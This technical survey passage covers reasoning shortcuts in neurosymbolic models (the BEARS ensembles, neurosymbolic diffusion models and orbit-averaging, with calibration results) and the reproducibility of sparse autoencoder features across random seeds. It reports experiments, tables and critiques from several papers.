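Real models do not fit their labels perfectly, which adds disagreement unrelated to shortcuts. If two models each misclassify a concept on 3% of images, at random and independently, they will differ on about 6%. The list of fixed and open concept values from the first step shows which images can be used to measure this baseline. Under the stop rule, the labels fix both concepts whenever the car may go, so any disagreement on those images must come from ordinary errors or a false assumption. Disagreement on "stop" images matters to the extent that it exceeds the rate on those images.

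The two steps can also give conflicting results. If the count of shortcuts is zero but well-fitted models still disagree strongly, one of the assumptions behind the count is probably false. If the count is positive but the models agree, training is biased toward one grounding, and only concept labels or a different kind of test can show whether that grounding is correct.

### BEARS: training models to disagree

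Because ordinary runs may share a preference, Marconato and colleagues designed a method that pushes them apart. BEARS, short for "BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts", trains the members of an ensemble one after another. Member t is trained to maximise

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ · KL(pₜ ‖ p̄ₜ) + γ₂ · H(pₜ)

where pₜ is its distribution over concept combinations and p̄ₜ is the average over all members so far, including itself. The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards concepts that differ from those of the earlier members, and the third rewards uncertainty within the new member. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. Since the new member is part of the average, its divergence from that average cannot exceed log₂ t bits, so moving ever further away brings no endless reward.

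This objective is based on the idea that, among models that get the labels right, the one most uncertain about its concepts is preferable. It can be uncertain only about concepts that the labels don't determine, so users can treat its uncertainty as a warning. Marconato and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble can reach this optimum. In the worst case it would need one member for every label-preserving map, but they expect far fewer to suffice as long as the members disagree about the undetermined concepts.

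Their MNIST-Half task uses handwritten digits in the four sums that Takemura and colleagues also analysed (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4), and the same network reads both digits. The two shortcuts are again to read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 respectively, or as 4, 1 and 2.

The researchers applied a five-member BEARS ensemble to DeepProbLog, the probabilistic-logic system, and compared it with four other ways of reducing overconfidence. Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions made with different random neurons switched off. The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the parameters of one trained model. A probabilistic concept bottleneck model outputs a distribution for each concept instead of a single value. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, here with a diversity term that does not take the rule into account. All results are averages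 over five seeds.

| Method | Label ECE | Concept ECE | Concept ECE, unseen digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Before any correction, label ECE was 0.02 and label accuracy was 98%, so the problem was not visible in the label metrics. The ordinary deep ensemble reduced concept ECE only to 0.64, which suggests that its members had mostly learned the same shortcut. BEARS reduced it to 0.37. In two other systems, BEARS reduced concept ECE by similar amounts, from 0.71 to 0.38 for Semantic Loss, which penalises predictions that break the rule, and from 0.70 to 0.36 for Logic Tensor Networks, which turn the rule into a differentiable score.

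Concept accuracy for DeepProbLog was 43% with every one of these methods. Either shortcut would score the same if the seven ordered pairs of digits are equally common, because six of the fourteen digits are 0s or 1s and both shortcuts misread every 2, 3 and 4. BEARS therefore lowered the ensemble's confidence in its concepts without making them more accurate.

Under the definition given earlier, a model that is certain of every digit and right about 43% of them has an ECE of 0.57, so the researchers probably calculated ECE differently. The comparison between methods is therefore safer to use than any single ECE value.

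BEARS was uncertain about every digit value except 0. It was uncertain about 1 because the second shortcut also reads images of 3 as 1. This makes the output "1" unreliable, even though the sum 0 + 1 = 1 forces the model to read images of 1 correctly. It therefore helps to examine entropy both by model output and by kind of image.

A harder version, MNIST-Even-Odd, uses eight pairs of digits, each either both even or both odd. The sums don't determine the value of any of the ten digits, and 49 shortcuts are possible. With BEARS, DeepProbLog's concept ECE fell from 0.81 to 0.25, compared with 0.69 for the deep ensemble. But DeepProbLog alone predicted 71% of the sums correctly and the BEARS version 93%, so part of the improvement in ECE may come from a better fit to the labels.

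On BDD-OIA, a driving task, the researchers used 20 ensemble members because the number of possible shortcuts has hundreds of digits. DeepProbLog alone scored an F1 of 0.72 for actions and 0.34 for concepts.

| Method on BDD-OIA | Action F1 | Concept F1 | Mean concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
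| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| BEARS | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The improvement looked larger when the researchers grouped the concepts by the action they relate to. ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.14 for the concepts behind "forward" and "stop", from 0.79 to 0.10 for right turns and from 0.59 to 0.02 for left turns. With BEARS, the mean ECE over single concepts was 0.58, higher than in any of the three groups, so the two kinds of score are not on the same scale. A mean of 0.58 is still very poor, so although BEARS made the concept predictions on real driving images less misleading, their probabilities are still not trustworthy.

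The most practical result is a way to choose which objects to label when only a few can be labelled. Marconato and colleagues built a puzzle from images of coloured shapes, in which the model must recognise a pattern that two figures share and find it in a third. Colour and shape play the same role in the rule, so a model can solve the puzzle while using its "shape" output for colours. They first labelled ten red squares, without which the model could not learn the task. In each later round, they labelled the ten objects whose predicted colour and shape had the highest entropy.

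When the researchers used BEARS to choose which objects to label, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 labelled objects. When they used the entropy of a single DeepProbLog model, it levelled off at about 75%, no better than when they chose objects at random. The single model was confidently wrong, so its entropy did not identify the objects that needed labels. Disagreement between models did identify them, and for this purpose it only has to rank the objects roughly correctly.

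### Reading disagreement that training has forced

In ordinary training, the share of runs that end in each grounding estimates how often training leads there. With BEARS, the diversity term also affects that share. A three-to-two split between two readings of "red light" in a BEARS ensemble therefore means that a second reading exists and fits the labels about as well as the first, but not that ordinary training is about equally likely to produce either one.

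Agreement between ensemble members is more informative when the training objective rewards each new member for reading the concepts differently. If a new member still fails to find a different reading, that is better evidence that none is within reach than agreement among five ordinary runs. But this holds only if the reward has enough weight. Marconato and colleagues found that with small weights the members drift towards a single shortcut. One can check for this with a concept that the first step has shown to be open to more than one reading. If the members agree on that concept too, their agreement on the others is weak evidence.

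Too much pressure to disagree causes the opposite problem, because members can also disagree by getting the labels wrong. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf showed this with a variant of BEARS on a task in which the label reveals only whether a digit is 0, is 1 or 2, or is 3, 4 or 5. Label accuracy fell from 99.7% under mild pressure to 67.8% under stronger pressure, and the ensemble became badly calibrated even about the digit 0, which the labels determine. Disagreement is a sign of a shortcut only if each member still predicts the labels well on held-out data.

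The third term of the BEARS objective is also a problem, because it rewards each member for making uncertain concept predictions. The researchers set its weight to zero on both digit tasks, but on BDD-OIA they gave it a weight of 1, against 0.1 for the term that separates the members. The better calibration on driving images may therefore come more from uncertainty within each member than from differences between the members' concepts. The ECE alone can't distinguish these two sources, so the entropy would have to be split as above.

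### Why a single model cannot express the doubt

A single model that estimates its own uncertainty about open concepts would take less compute than several models. Most models that combine a neural extractor with rules cannot estimate this uncertainty, because they predict the concepts independently given the image. They multiply the probabilities of individual concepts to get the probability of a combination, which keeps the logical calculations fast.

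An image with a red light and no pedestrian is labelled "stop". The label doesn't show whether the reason is a red light or a pedestrian, so a model that reflects this uncertainty might give probability 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only". Both imply "stop", so the label would have probability 1. A model that treats the two concepts as independent, with probability r for a red light and p for a pedestrian, gives "stop" a probability of 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p). With r = p = 0.5 this is only 0.75, because the model also gives probability 0.25 to "neither". The value reaches 1 only if r or p is 1. Training on the labels therefore pushes this model to become certain of at least one of the concepts, although the data gives no reason to choose that one.

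In the XOR task the restriction is tighter. If the two digits in an image differ, a model that fits the labels perfectly must give "different" a probability of 1. That probability is r(1 − p) + p(1 − r), which equals 1 only when r = 1 and p = 0, or r = 0 and p = 1, so the model must assign probability 1 to a single value for each digit.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that treats its concepts as independent can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of them, so its uncertainty can't reveal the shortcuts that involve those combinations. The proof answers researchers who doubted that the independence assumption limits such systems in practice. It also means that low entropy in one such model is no evidence about its concepts, because the training objective would have produced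 it anyway.

An ensemble avoids the restriction even if each member predicts its concepts independently, because averaging independent distributions generally doesn't give an independent one. Averaging models A and B equally gives exactly the distribution described above. The right way to predict the action is to apply the rule to each model and then average the results, which gives "stop" a probability of 1. Averaging the concept probabilities first and then applying the rule as if the concepts were independent gives 0.75 again.

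### A diffusion model in place of an ensemble

A single model can also express this doubt if it predicts concepts one after another. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model. It starts with every concept hidden. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts from the image and the concepts already revealed, then reveals some more. In the driving example, it might first reveal "red light" as present in half of its samples and absent in the other half. It would then reveal "pedestrian" as absent in the samples with a red light and present in those without one. Every sample implies "stop", but the samples are split evenly between the two readings.

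Training uses no concept labels. The model proposes concept values that fit the known label, hides some of them and learns to restore them. A second term in the training objective rewards correct labels, and a third rewards spreading the proposals over all the values that fit the known label. To predict a label, the researchers draw many samples, apply the rule to each and take the most frequent result. The spread of the samples serves the same purpose as disagreement in an ensemble, but as with BEARS, the training objective explicitly rewards it.

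The researchers compared their model with DeepProbLog and BEARS over ten seeds.

| Task | Measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | Concept accuracy | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| MNIST-Half | Concept ECE | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | Concept accuracy | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd | Concept ECE | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| BDD-OIA | Action F1 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
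| BDD-OIA | Concept F1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| BDD-OIA | Concept ECE | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The diffusion model is far better calibrated than BEARS on the digit tasks, but BEARS is slightly ahead on the BDD-OIA driving images. The digit results also depend on how the researchers compute the entropy term. The figures above come from a version that counts only concept values consistent with the label. A simpler version, the only one with driving results, ignores the label. Its concept ECE on MNIST-Half was 0.38, no better than BEARS. The BDD-OIA values also differ greatly from those in the BEARS paper, where DeepProbLog alone had a concept ECE of 0.84, so comparisons make sense only within one paper.

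The rise in concept accuracy on MNIST-Half is surprising, because the sums fit the two shortcuts as well as they fit the correct reading. The rise must come from some other property of the model or its training, and there is no reason to expect a similar rise on another task.

### Comparisons since then

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) compared these approaches on their task with six digits and three labels, and added orbit-averaging, which needs neither an ensemble nor retraining. It takes a single trained model, applies every reversible relabelling of the digits that preserves the task labels, and averages the results. If the model assigns probability 0.98 to an image being a 3, averaging over all reorderings of 3, 4 and 5 gives each digit a probability of about a third. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf also tested a loss proposed by van Krieken and colleagues that trains a model towards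 equal probabilities for all values consistent with the label.

| Method | Label accuracy | ECE on digits the labels leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 0.996 | 0.588 |
| Orbit-averaging | 0.996 | 0.013 |
| Loss with equal-probability targets | 0.995 | 0.054 |
| Diffusion model, 4 training epochs | 0.993 | 0.049 |
| Diffusion model, 40 training epochs | 0.997 | 0.021 |
| BEARS, mild pressure | 0.997 | 0.102 |

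Orbit-averaging performs best because researchers derive the relabelings from the rule and supply them to the method, which then makes the model exactly as uncertain as those relabelings imply. This is a good way to present the result of the first step to a user. It doesn't test what models learn, though, because it would return the same even split if every training run had found the correct concepts. Training several models independently can reveal preferences or other results that the rule does not predict.

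The same researchers ran an experiment on XOR, where a model can flip both bits without affecting the label. Of 20 ordinary runs, 55% learned the flipped version, with an average confidence of 0.98. The researchers then formed two ensembles of ten. One happened to contain five models of each kind, and its concept ECE was 0.005. The other must have been split six to four, and its ECE was 0.589. A six-to-four split still has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, so the disagreement was enough to identify the concept as open in both ensembles. The second ensemble's ECE was high because the majority was wrong on nearly every image, and even an average confidence of about 0.6 is too high for that. An ensemble can therefore detect open concepts very well even when the probabilities it reports for them are badly calibrated.

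XOR also shows that high entropy can be misleading on its own. When Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained an independent model with the equal-probability loss, it gave every bit a probability of 0.5, which has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, and its concept ECE was only 0.016. Its label accuracy was 50%, so it had learned nothing. The diffusion model also failed to learn the task in two of 20 runs. Label accuracy was needed to distinguish these failures from awareness of a shortcut, because entropy and ECE could not.

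### Ensemble size, variation and cost

How many models to train depends on how rare the alternative groundings are. If there are two possible groundings and the runs are independent, the probability that both appear is as follows:

| Number of runs | Equally likely | 80% and 20% | 95% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 94% | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% | 64% |

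Five runs, the number Marconato and colleagues used for their smaller tasks, are enough to find an alternative about as common as the main one, but not to declare a concept safe. To have a 95% chance of finding a grounding that occurs in one run out of 20, you need about 59 runs, and at that point it makes more sense to train the models to differ or to label some images. Two models can be enough if their readings conflict, so it is reasonable to start with a few and add more only for concepts on which they agree.

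The ensemble members should start from different random parameters. Dropout and the Laplace approximation explore only parameters near those of one trained model, while alternative groundings usually lie outside that region, which is probably why these methods made so little difference on MNIST-Half. Different parameters do not guarantee different concepts, because many parameter settings compute the same function, so BEARS measures diversity in the concept predictions rather than in the parameters.

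One can also vary the architecture or the training images, but disagreements are then harder to interpret because both affect which shortcuts are possible, as the counts in the first step showed. For example, if a network that processes each object separately disagrees with one that processes the whole scene, the second may have more shortcuts available. It makes sense to vary only the random seed first, then add other changes one at a time.

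The computation required grows in proportion to the number of models. Ordinary runs can proceed in parallel, but BEARS trains its members in sequence because each one needs the predictions of all the earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that a training batch on MNIST-Half took 0.011 units of time for DeepProbLog alone, 0.017 for a deep-ensemble member and 0.073 for the fifth BEARS member, nearly seven times as long as DeepProbLog. The diffusion model needs only one training run, but in the comparison above it took ten times as many epochs to reach its best result, and it must draw many samples for every prediction.

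For a large extractor, it takes less compute to train one shared image network and repeat only the layers that produce the concepts. The BDD-OIA experiments came close to this, since all their models started from the same precomputed image features. But if the shared features do not distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, every model will confuse the two, and varying the later layers will not reveal the problem.

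## Match concepts across runs when they have no names

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no fixed order, because reordering them changes neither the reconstructions nor the training loss. If we train the same SAE twice with different random seeds, feature 17 of the first run has no special relation to feature 17 of the second. Comparing features by number would show almost total disagreement even if both runs learned exactly the same features. We have to pair the features first, and the pairing rule affects how stable the vocabulary looks.

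### Pairing features by direction

Each feature has a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstructed activation when it fires. The usual way to compare two features is the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Best-match scoring pairs each feature in run A with the most similar feature in run B, even if several features share a partner. One-to-one matching pairs each feature with a different partner so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, which researchers also use to name learned concepts afterwards.

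Here is an invented case with three features per run.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Best-match scoring pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2, for an average of 0.83. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once, so its best assignment pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3, and A3 with B2. The total is 0.95 + 0.20 + 0.75 = 1.90, which lowers the average to 0.63. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, all three features of run A reappear in run B under best-match scoring, but only two do under one-to-one matching. Best-match scoring also gives a different result when it starts from run B, because B3 has no good match in run A.

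Which rule is better here depends on what A1 and A2 are. If run A split "red light" into a daytime and a night-time feature while run B kept a single one, best-match scoring counts both as recovered even though run B does not separate them, while one-to-one matching forces one of them into a meaningless pair. On real dictionaries the choice may matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used best-match scoring with a threshold of 0.7, and switching to one-to-one matching gave a set of matched features that overlapped with the original set by 98%.

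A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so the threshold is lenient. Chance matches are still unlikely, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, no feature reached 0.7. The greater risk is that a feature matches a close neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched features fire on the same text. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match, so most matches above the threshold were real counterparts in their dictionaries.

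The average cosine is more informative when reported with the share of features above the threshold. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) takes an average near 0.5 as a first sign that half the concepts survive a change of seed and the other half are new, but it could also mean that every feature has a mediocre match. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) found an average of 0.35 in SAEs trained on small physics networks, yet only about 1.5% of the features reached 0.7.

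### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025) drew attention to the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data and different seeds. According to Lim and colleagues, the runs shared only about 30% of their features.

Such a percentage doesn't tell us which features to trust. To find out, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the activations of GPT-2, a small language model, at layer 7. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature values for each token and set the rest to zero, with k = 64. All runs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting parameters. The researchers chose one run as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

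p = (number of other runs with a feature at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

The average was about 0.75. A feature counted as stable if it had a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs (p ≥ 0.95), and unstable if it had a match in four or fewer (p ≤ 0.05). About half the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

Few projects can do 96 runs. Two or three are enough to estimate the overall share of matching features, but not to judge a single feature. A feature that reappears in 80% of runs will match in both of two further runs only 64% of the time. For a feature that reappears in 75% of runs, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.04 with 95 comparisons and about 0.3 with two.

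Stability also depends heavily on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same GPT-2 layer. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
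| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

The most stable type of SAE reconstructs worst, which suggests a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off isn't strict, because the denser JumpReLU SAE reconstructs as well as the densest TopK SAE but has a third as many unstable features. Studies also disagree about how the types rank. Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, while Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports a suggestion that different numbers of dead features may explain part of the disagreement.

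In the main GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable features fell as the SAEs were trained on more data, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The share also depended on the model and dictionary size. It was 0.5% with 16,384 features at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, and 47% with 65,536 features at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Published stability figures can differ widely even for the same layer of the same model. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable across three seeds at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that fewer than 10% of ordinary TopK features at that layer had a cosine above 0.7 with a feature in another run. The dictionaries differed in size and training details. Training length may account for much of the gap, since in Lim and colleagues' own runs the stable share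 of labelled features rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. A stability figure therefore depends on the whole training recipe as well as the network.

### What stable and unstable features respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each feature from the texts that activate it. They kept the explanations that predicted activations reasonably well and counted the words in them. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature fires on words that begin with "Tro", while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The difference was consistent enough for GPT-5 to sort explanations into the two classes with 88% accuracy without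 being told what the classes were.

Unstable features also fire less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones. To test whether they matter less only because they fire less often, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference in frequency. They set the features to zero, measured the explained variance of the resulting reconstruction, and put it back into GPT-2 to see how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing the unstable features did little damage by either measure, while removing the stable ones did much more.

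The reproducible part of the vocabulary is thus also the part that GPT-2's predictions depend on most. This is evidence that it is useful, though reproducibility and influence on predictions may well have a common cause. SAE training rewards good reconstruction, so nearly every run has to learn the directions that account for much of the activation. But a rare concept can matter to a user and still contribute little to reconstruction. If an SAE of a driving model had a feature for a child running into the road, that feature could easily be unstable.

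### Different features, same subspace

An unstable feature may be noise, or it may be one of several ways to describe something that every run has learned. Suppose run A has three features along the x, y and z axes, and run B has three along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No feature in one run has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so all six count as unstable. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so either set can describe any activation in it.

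Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions each group of features occupies, using the effective rank. If σₖ are the singular values of the matrix of decoder vectors and sₖ = σₖ / Σσⱼ, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ sₖ ln sₖ)

The effective rank equals the full number of dimensions if the vectors spread evenly in all directions, and it is smaller if they concentrate in a few. With groups of equal size, it was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. The researchers then took the main directions of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable features they captured. They captured nearly as much as that run's own main directions did.

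The evidence is good, but the unstable features are low-dimensional only in a relative sense. They still occupy roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, and a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of another run's features by chance. The agreement is stronger evidence for the top 50 directions, where chance would give only about 7%.

To test whether a shared subspace alone can cause instability, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The features they learned in the plane reappeared across runs only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly, but the subspaces those features spanned overlapped much more than expected by chance.

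The mechanism therefore works in principle, and Gerasimov and colleagues are careful to add that it needn't explain every unstable feature in a real model. The result also counts against the idea that the different versions were equally good. The plane contained 20 true features, and the SAEs missed them. When the researchers clustered what the SAEs had failed to reconstruct on selected examples, they partly recovered those features, so the information was in the data. (This repair used the known number of true features, so it doesn't carry over to real networks.)

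### Compare with a network that has learned nothing

An SAE always returns a dictionary, even if the network has no learned concepts to find, so it is useful to run the same procedure on a network with random weights. Heap and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the SAEs trained on random transformers still had features with plausible automatic explanations.

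Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with a randomly initialised GPT-2 and also measured stability. The trained network kept a large set of stable features over a wide range of matching thresholds. In the random network, the stable share collapsed, leaving most features unstable. The automatic explanations could still score highly on the random network, probably because it passes on information about the word it received. A feature can therefore fire on one word and be easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about that word.

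A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a trained network represents the concept, and stability adds information that the explanation lacks. The random-network control takes little compute because the random network itself needs no training, so it makes sense to run it for each new architecture instead of relying on the GPT-2 result. If a similar share of concepts is stable in the trained and random networks, the stability comes from the data or the method and is not evidence of what the network learned.

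### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues tried to avoid repeated training by predicting stability from one dictionary. They labelled a feature stable if it matched in both of two other runs and unstable if it matched in neither, and left out those that matched in only one. They trained a simple classifier on six statistics, including how often a feature fires and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87, so it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Firing frequency alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

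The best single predictor of whether a feature would reappear was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.82. Crowded features were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since an isolated direction seems easier to find again and a crowded region leaves more freedom to rotate. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run represents with several features. In the check on activations, agreement was highest for the most crowded features, so it is unlikely that they match only because some feature always lies within 46 degrees of them.

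A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 against a possible 0.82, but only after the statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's own range. Without rescaling it scored 0.41, worse than guessing. It also transferred poorly from an early stage of training to a late one. Its data excluded features that matched in only one of the two other runs, so its accuracy over a whole dictionary is probably lower. The classifier is a good way to decide which features to examine first, but its prediction that a feature would reappear is weaker evidence than seeing the feature reappear.

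### Methods that raise stability

Some researchers change the training so that more features reappear across runs. This helps only if the extra agreement comes from what the data contain, and published gains vary widely on this point.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They counted a feature as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same one-to-one pair, both with a cosine above 0.7. Among live features in Pythia-70M, the shared proportion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in their main comparison the penalty also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, which a smaller SAE without the penalty might achieve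 too.

Another approach constrains each feature's encoder and decoder vectors, which ordinary training lets point in unrelated directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, force their dot product to equal 1 for every feature. On Gemma-2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, the aligned runs were more similar to each other than ordinary runs were throughout training. Unlike the weight penalty, the method also reduced dead features to nearly zero, so a shrinking dictionary can't explain the greater similarity.

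Another option, which takes more compute, is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible and briefly retrained them. The retrained set reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some features became less reproducible during retraining, so stability needs to be measured again afterwards.

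### Archetypal autoencoders and shared starting points

The largest reported gain came from Fel and colleagues. In their archetypal SAE, the dictionary D is

D = WC + Λ

where C holds fixed reference points, W forms weighted averages of them and Λ is a small correction. The reference points are cluster centres of real activations, so every feature stays close to the data. On the vision model DINOv2, the average one-to-one cosine between runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE.

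Brzozowski and Chung argue that this stability comes from the starting point. The published pseudocode sets W to the identity matrix at the start of training, so the initial dictionary is C. All runs use the same C, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. If they are still similar at the end, the features may not have moved far. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, or agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that start apart move together. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features.

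They tested this by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same cluster centres as its starting dictionary. The table lists the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between matched features, so lower values mean more agreement.

| SAE and starting point | DINOv2 (vision) | Pythia-160M (language) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

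With a shared start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. The researchers also trained archetypal SAEs from random starting points on Pythia-160M and measured the distance between runs, this time with best-match scoring. Over 50 million tokens, the distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35, while ordinary SAEs reached about 0.17. The archetypal constraint slowed the runs' convergence in this setting.

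Brzozowski and Chung found a second problem in the cosine itself. If all activations share a large average component, directions that otherwise differ look similar. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after we subtract their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Fel and colleagues wrote that they standardised their data, which would remove the effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

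The argument about the shared start is convincing because anyone can check it in the pseudocode. The evidence that the constraint itself doesn't help is weaker, since it comes from one class of images and one layer of a language model, with no search over settings. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The criticism also doesn't refute their other results. On collages of known objects, an archetypal SAE had features that detected the objects with 95% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK. The method may therefore find better features even if its stability figure is misleading.

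Anyone measuring stability should therefore start each decoder from different random values, subtract the mean activation, and plot the distance between runs during training as well as at the end.

### Does instability mean a bad vocabulary?

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from a known dictionary of features in each of 16 settings, which varied the number of features and how unevenly they occurred. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the true features (r = 0.90). TopK SAEs recovered a dictionary of 3,072 equally common features with an average cosine of 0.98, but only 0.18 for 12,288 features. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a separate optimisation for each input recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, so the instability of ordinary SAEs was avoidable on this data.

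The correlation is limited evidence about real networks. It compares whole dictionaries, and easy settings raise both agreement and recovery, so it doesn't show that the more stable features within one dictionary are more correct. It also depends on there being a single correct dictionary, but a real network may represent some things in several dimensions with no preferred axes. For example, a position on a map can be fully described by its north and east coordinates or by its north-east and north-west coordinates. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* and conclude that we should expect different seeds to give different features.

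If several dictionaries are equally valid, conclusions about what the network does should hold whichever one we use. Patil and colleagues claim to have found a conclusion that does. They studied networks trained to solve six physical equations, and trained three SAEs on each network. To measure a feature's effect, they subtracted its contribution from the network's activations and recorded where in space and time the solution changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the domain, compared with 59% of the domain for principal components. They conclude that this localisation is stable although the features are not.

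Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They measured how the localisation varied between separately trained networks, using one SAE for each, so they did not test whether another SAE of the same network would give the same result. They put the spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their results table lists spreads from 0.11 to 0.33. A proper test would take the best-matching feature for a concept from each of the three SAEs of one network, remove each in turn and compare the changes. This corrected experiment is worth running because it would show whether a finding still holds when the vocabulary changes.

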